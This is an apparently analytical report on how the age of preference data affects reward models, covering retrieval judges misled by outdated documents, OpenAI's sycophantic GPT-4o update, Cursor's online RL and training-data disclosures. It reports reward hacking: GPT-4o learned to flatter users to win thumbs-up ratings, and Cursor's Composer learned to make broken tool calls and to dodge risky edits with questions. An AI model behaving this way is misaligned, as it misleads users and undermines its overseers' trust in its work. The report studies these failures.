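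Bad search results may now be the greater risk. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests cases in which an outdated document makes a model abandon an answer that it had right. Shah and colleagues found that even a missing entry can do this. They gave judges the texts of both the old and the new standard, along with a record of replacements from which they had removed half the entries. For a missing entry, the record listed the old standard as still in force. This is how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

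| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The test is small and covers one kind of document, but the losses are too large to be due to chance. A developer who adds retrieval should therefore tell the judge that the results may be incomplete, but this warning also brought back most of the false alarms that the record had prevented.

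Fresh comparisons show directly how present-day raters would choose between the two emails about working from home, while a date or a search result does not. A search might find articles on office etiquette, but the judge would still have to guess how people weigh tact against brevity. Fresh comparisons also expose the reward model to newer models' answers.

| Remedy | Changed facts | Changed judgments | Newer models' answers |
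|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Only facts the model already knows | No | No |
| Retrieval for the judge | Yes, if the results are current | No | No |
| Fresh pairs | Only facts that the pairs cover | Yes, on the subjects covered | Yes |

Fresh pairs have their own complication, because raters' standards change even when the models don't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on the Arena comparison site. For more than a year, voters rejected both answers more and more often, even when the two models had not changed. The trend appeared within individual voters as well as among newcomers. But in 2024, when voters did choose, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start. This is reassuring for reward models trained on comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, but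 less so for developers who treat a fixed score as "good enough". The stability is also an average over all subjects, so preferences could still have reversed on a few of them.

### A test across years

The missing experiment would have people label the same prompts in different years, then score those prompts with reward models trained on each year's data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) ran a related test on headline writing. It trained one model on news from the first half of 1994 to 2003 and another on news from the second half, with similar amounts of data, and tested both on later headlines. Training on the older data cut the model's advantage over a simple baseline by about half. Some of the change between periods was trivial, such as newspapers replacing "U.S." with "US", so a drop in performance across years need not reflect any change in what people value.

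To test reward models, a developer could start with 3,000 prompts from a dataset labelled in 2023: 1,000 whose answers have since changed, 1,000 about manners, politics or other social judgments, and 1,000 on stable subjects such as why bread goes stale. In 2026, people would relabel the original response pairs, following the 2023 instructions. They would also label a new pair written by current models for each prompt.

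The developer would then train two reward models from the same base model, one on comparisons from 2023 and one on the same number from 2026, leaving out the test prompts and repeating each run with several random seeds. The developer would test both against the 2026 labels. For each kind of pair, the table shows what it would mean if the 2023 model did worse than the 2026 model.

| Test pairs | Likely cause of a deficit |
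|---|---|
| Old answers, changed facts | Outdated facts |
| Old answers, social judgments | Changed judgments |
| New answers, stable subjects | Unfamiliar answers |
| Old answers, stable subjects | Different raters or collection methods |

The last row is the control, and any deficit there should be subtracted from the deficits in the other rows. The control is needed because reward models can also learn differences in how the data was collected. In the second dataset that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, where a single model wrote all the answers to each prompt, the reward models memorised traits of people recruited in a later wave. If each group had 1,000 pairs and the two reward models disagreed on a quarter of them, the sampling error on the difference in accuracy would be about 1.6 points, so a deficit of five points would be clear.

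Several people should label each pair, and a second group should label a sample of the pairs in the same year as the first. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement between raters would look like a change of opinion. Raters should always pick the better answer and record separately whether both are bad, so that rising standards don't distort the choices.

The labels on changed facts need checking on the day of the test. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. With outdated labels, the 2023 reward model would score well for agreeing with them, and the more current model would be marked wrong.

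Repeating the experiment on a base model with more recent pre-training data would show how much of the deficit on facts comes from the base model. If a newer base model removed that deficit, collecting new comparisons would be an expensive way to fix it. If the 2023 model did worse only on new answers, the developer would need comparisons of current models' answers but could keep the old labels. If it did worse on social judgments, the developer would need to relabel the old pairs on those subjects as well as add new ones.

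## How often deployed and open models refresh their preference data

A reward model trained on comparisons from 2023 can mislead a policy only while a developer still trains with it, so it matters how often developers collect new comparisons and train released models on them. Developers often announce new models but rarely say when the comparisons behind them were made. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few detailed accounts of single products and from reports on open models, whose developers often name their datasets.

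### Four dates

The date on which people or other models compared the answers in the preference data is separate from a model's knowledge cutoff, its release date, and the dates of any changes to its written instructions. Developers normally describe how current a model is by its knowledge cutoff, the date up to which it knows the world well, which depends mostly on pre-training text. The release date is when customers can first use the model. The written instructions include the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, which the developer can change.

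Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. According to the *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), which EU law requires, Anthropic collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, and the corpus includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Neither document gives a separate date for the preference data, so labellers might have made most of those comparisons in the spring of 2026 or several years earlier.

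A new version number doesn't necessarily mean new preference data. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on preference data it had already used for another model. A developer can also retrain a model several times without changing its name.

Changes to written instructions are the easiest to mistake for new preference training. Anthropic tests its models on 1,350 pairs of political requests and records how often they acknowledge other points of view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 41.4% of the time when testers used it directly and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells it to engage even-handedly. The older Sonnet 5 scored 45.7% directly and 52.9% on claude.ai. Sonnet 5.5 looks slightly worse than Sonnet 5 without the instructions but clearly better with them, so a user who saw only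 claude.ai could credit the improvement to newer preference data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest published account of an update that went wrong because of new feedback data. OpenAI says it usually fine-tunes a model on ideal answers, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. Some signals reward correct, helpful or safe answers, and others reward answers that users like or that follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before launch.

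The April update to GPT-4o was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and "fresher data", which OpenAI did not describe further. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a preference pair, each rating covers a single answer, and it comes only from users who choose to click. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

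OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In this example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, the reference model gives both the same probability, and β is 0.2. Three changes each raise the flattering answer's relative reward by 0.4.

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
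|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.6 | 4.7% |
| Two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

A tester who tried each change separately would see flattery in about one answer in twenty, and might well approve all three.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model but failed to catch its sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so the test was a poor check on that signal. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong.

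OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt could alter the model's behaviour within hours because it requires no training. Restoring the old model undid everything in the update, including any changes that had worked.

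In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The second post, on 2 May, had more specific promises:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
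- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates. It had not proactively announced this one, because it expected the change to be slight.

OpenAI's two posts leave it unclear whether thumbs ratings were new to training. In the first, OpenAI said that it ordinarily uses them to shape its models. In the second, it said that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs data risky. His reading is plausible, but OpenAI may have used the ratings earlier in some other way.

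OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training, the stage that includes preference training, so people using GPT-4o encountered several differently trained versions within a year. However, OpenAI may not have collected new preferences for each update, because a developer can repeat post-training with different settings on the same comparisons.

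### Learning from programmers within hours

The fastest documented updates come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

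0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training on this reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The reinforcement learning method requires suggestions written by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025 a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 cycles a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. With an original acceptance rate of 30%, for example, every 70 rejections would have fallen to about 49.

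Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions before deploying it. In an A/B test, these updates raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

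Cursor also had to fix two faults in the reward. At first it discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer was therefore never penalized for a broken call, and it learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts such calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, while asking a clarifying question could not be penalized, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

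These cycles are almost purely sequential updating, because the method depends on fresh data and gets little use from old data. Regression tests are the only protection against forgetting that Cursor describes, and it doesn't specify how large a loss counts as significant. If a developer allowed a loss of 0.1 points per version and compared each version only with the one before, a model updated every five hours could lose about 14 points in a month without failing a test. Comparing every version with the same older one would prevent this.

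Cursor's speed is a poor guide to chat assistants, since its data contains no preference pairs. A programmer usually responds to an edit within an hour, and code that stays in place is decent evidence that the edit was useful. But someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave their job may not know for a year whether the advice was good. A thumbs-up given a minute later measures how the answer felt, and training on such feedback led GPT-4o to flatter people. Jain writes that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release named models every few months. Jain, a competitor of those providers, gives no evidence for this generalisation, though it roughly matches the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o.

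### What developers disclose about current models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The template has a field for the latest date on which the developer acquired any training data, but none for the date of preference data. It also lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates.

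| Model | Latest date of data collection | Preference data | Data from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Some data up to July 2026 | Included, without a date | Chats may be used if the user sends feedback or gives permission |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some data "no later than 6 August 2026" | Not mentioned | ChatGPT and Codex interactions may be used, subject to privacy settings |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 | Included, without a date | Included |

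The GPT-6 Astra entry is the most precise, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI refreshes the model's preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the end of its web crawling to about May 2026, so the data from as late as August probably came from elsewhere. It could include users' conversations, examples written by hired professionals, text generated by other models, or new preference pairs. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so at least some of its training data may have been only four weeks old. The summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it might not change straight away if OpenAI later trained Astra on new comparisons. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, though, a provider that trains a model on additional data has to update its summary at least every six months.

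Asked when it collected the data for Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and added that it may update models periodically. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training data. If Google had collected its last comparison in January 2025, its preference data would have been ten months old when it released the model that November. It seems much more likely that Google gave the cutoff because it usually reports that date, not because collection ended then. Meta (2026) also gave a knowledge cutoff, April 2026, for its image model Muse Image. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' openness, marked Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed".

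Meta says it doesn't provide a single date because it collects data on a rolling basis, including from people's interactions with its AI, so its datasets have no common starting point. This fairly describes how a large company works, but a developer that collects data this way can still publish the share from each period. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows that the company revised its summary for the language model Muse Spark in July 2026, three months after the model's release. The revision doesn't imply that Meta retrained the model, since it may only have corrected the wording.

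Mistral, the French developer, was slower to publish. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised Mistral, OpenAI and Google for offering only brief descriptions of the training data for new models in 2025, although all three had signed a code of practice that commits them to publishing summaries. Mistral has now published summaries for several models, including Mistral Large 3. The template doesn't require the date when labellers compared answers, so even a complete summary may omit it.

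Researchers at Trinity College Dublin track and grade these documents. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and, on a preliminary analysis, 46 models that should have one but apparently don't, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. These are some of its grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
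| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades cover the whole summary, so a high grade doesn't mean the developer dated its preference data. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives a knowledge cutoff for Claude Opus 5 but no longer does so for models released from September 2026 onwards, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

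### Open models and the age of their comparisons

Developers can publish a model's weights without describing its data. DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 are both open-weight models, and for Gemma 4 Google again listed a knowledge cutoff as the collection date. But other open developers name the preference datasets they train on, so readers can estimate how old the comparisons were.

People labelled some of these datasets, and language models labelled others. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers written by a range of models. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, used GPT-4o to judge the preference pairs for its earlier, openly documented Tulu 3 models. Paid annotators made the comparisons in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

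The gap in this table is the model's year minus the dataset's publication year. Collection must have ended by publication, so the oldest comparisons may predate the model by more than the gap.

| Preference data | Published | Who judged the answers | Model trained on it | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | People | Bhandari and colleagues' test models (2026) | 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | Zephyr-7B-β (2023) | 0 |
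| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | Bhandari and colleagues' test models (2026) | 3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | People | Bhandari and colleagues' test models (2026) | 2 |
| Tulu 3 preference mix | 2024 | GPT-4o | Tulu 3 (2024) | 0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | People | Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | People | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | 1 |
| Olmo 3 preference mix | 2025 | A heuristic and GPT | Olmo 3 (2025) | 0 |

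The released models had fairly recent data, and the long gaps all come from research on forgetting. Researchers studying forgetting need well-known datasets with clearly different objectives, so they often use HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. LifeAlign and TPMM-DPO also used HH-RLHF, and FlipGuard used both. Much of the evidence on how well models retain preferences therefore comes from comparing answers that a current model would easily beat. The small gaps for released models are less reassuring than they look, because developers that rely on old data have less reason to name it.

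A single figure for the age of a model's preference data can be misleading. The data for Nvidia's latest models, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning, mixes new comparisons with an older blend, so the newest pairs may be a few months old and the oldest several years old. Without the size of each part, nobody outside Nvidia can tell which has more influence on the reward model.

Preference labels from a language model have two relevant dates, when the model made the comparisons and when people made the comparisons used to train it. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback date from 2023, but they reflect preferences that OpenAI had collected before then. If a developer used a 2026 model to judge the same answers again, every label would be new, even though no one had collected new human judgments for them. Labels assigned by a heuristic, such as always choosing the stronger model's answer, reflect people's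 current preferences even less.

By this stricter test, only HH-RLHF and the two HelpSteer sets in the table contain fresh human judgments. Nvidia published a new HelpSteer dataset each year from 2023 to 2025, the closest thing to a regular refresh of human comparisons in open data.

### How often, on the available evidence

The documented intervals run from hours to about a year, partly because developers were renewing different things.

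| System | Interval | What the developer renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | The policy, from accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | The policy, from users' responses to its work |
| Meta's social chatbots | About a month | The reward model, from new batches of comparisons |
| GPT-4o | About ten weeks | Post-training, with an unknown share of new comparisons |
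| HelpSteer datasets | About a year | Public human comparisons |

Anthropic's weekly loop in 2022 and Llama 2's fourteen batches were faster than most of these, but both took place before release. Meta's chatbots are the best evidence for a deployed chat product. The four reward models that Nie and colleagues tested in late 2024 had data cutoffs 25, 31 and 41 days apart. So a large company can keep refreshing human comparisons roughly every month, at least for chatbots meant for casual conversation.

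Developers' documents don't establish how often the preference data for the main assistants is refreshed. Anthropic and OpenAI probably add some new preference data for each major model, since both collected training data until shortly before release and both may train on users' feedback. Their reward models could still have learned mostly from comparisons several years old. Even a monthly refresh could leave some subjects, such as working from home or large weddings, without new comparisons for years, because users rate answers only to the questions they are currently asking.

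Outsiders can't easily use tests to work out when a model's preference data was refreshed. Pęzik and colleagues could estimate knowledge cutoffs because news events have known dates, but changes in taste rarely do. The 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift showed that GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, but not what OpenAI had trained it on in between. If a model suddenly starts giving shorter answers, the cause could be new preference comparisons, a new system prompt or a different weight on an old reward signal.

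A better date field wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 2 million pairs, of which 1.9 million date from 2023 and 100,000 from last month. It could truthfully report that its latest comparisons are a month old, although 95% of the data is from 2023. The developer would need to publish four things for each release:

- the share of preference pairs from each quarter;
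- the share that people labelled and the share that a model labelled, with the name of that model;
- the share collected since the previous release;
- whether it trained a new reward model or reused the old one.

Shares reveal little about a company's labelling budget, and they work just as well when collection is continuous. Developers probably have the dates already, since Nie and colleagues recorded the cutoff for each of their reward models to the day. The AI Accountability Lab notes that the EU intends to revise its template over time, and a field for these shares would fit next to the existing field. The shares would still not show whether the new pairs covered the subjects on which opinion had changed, unless the developer broke them down by subject.
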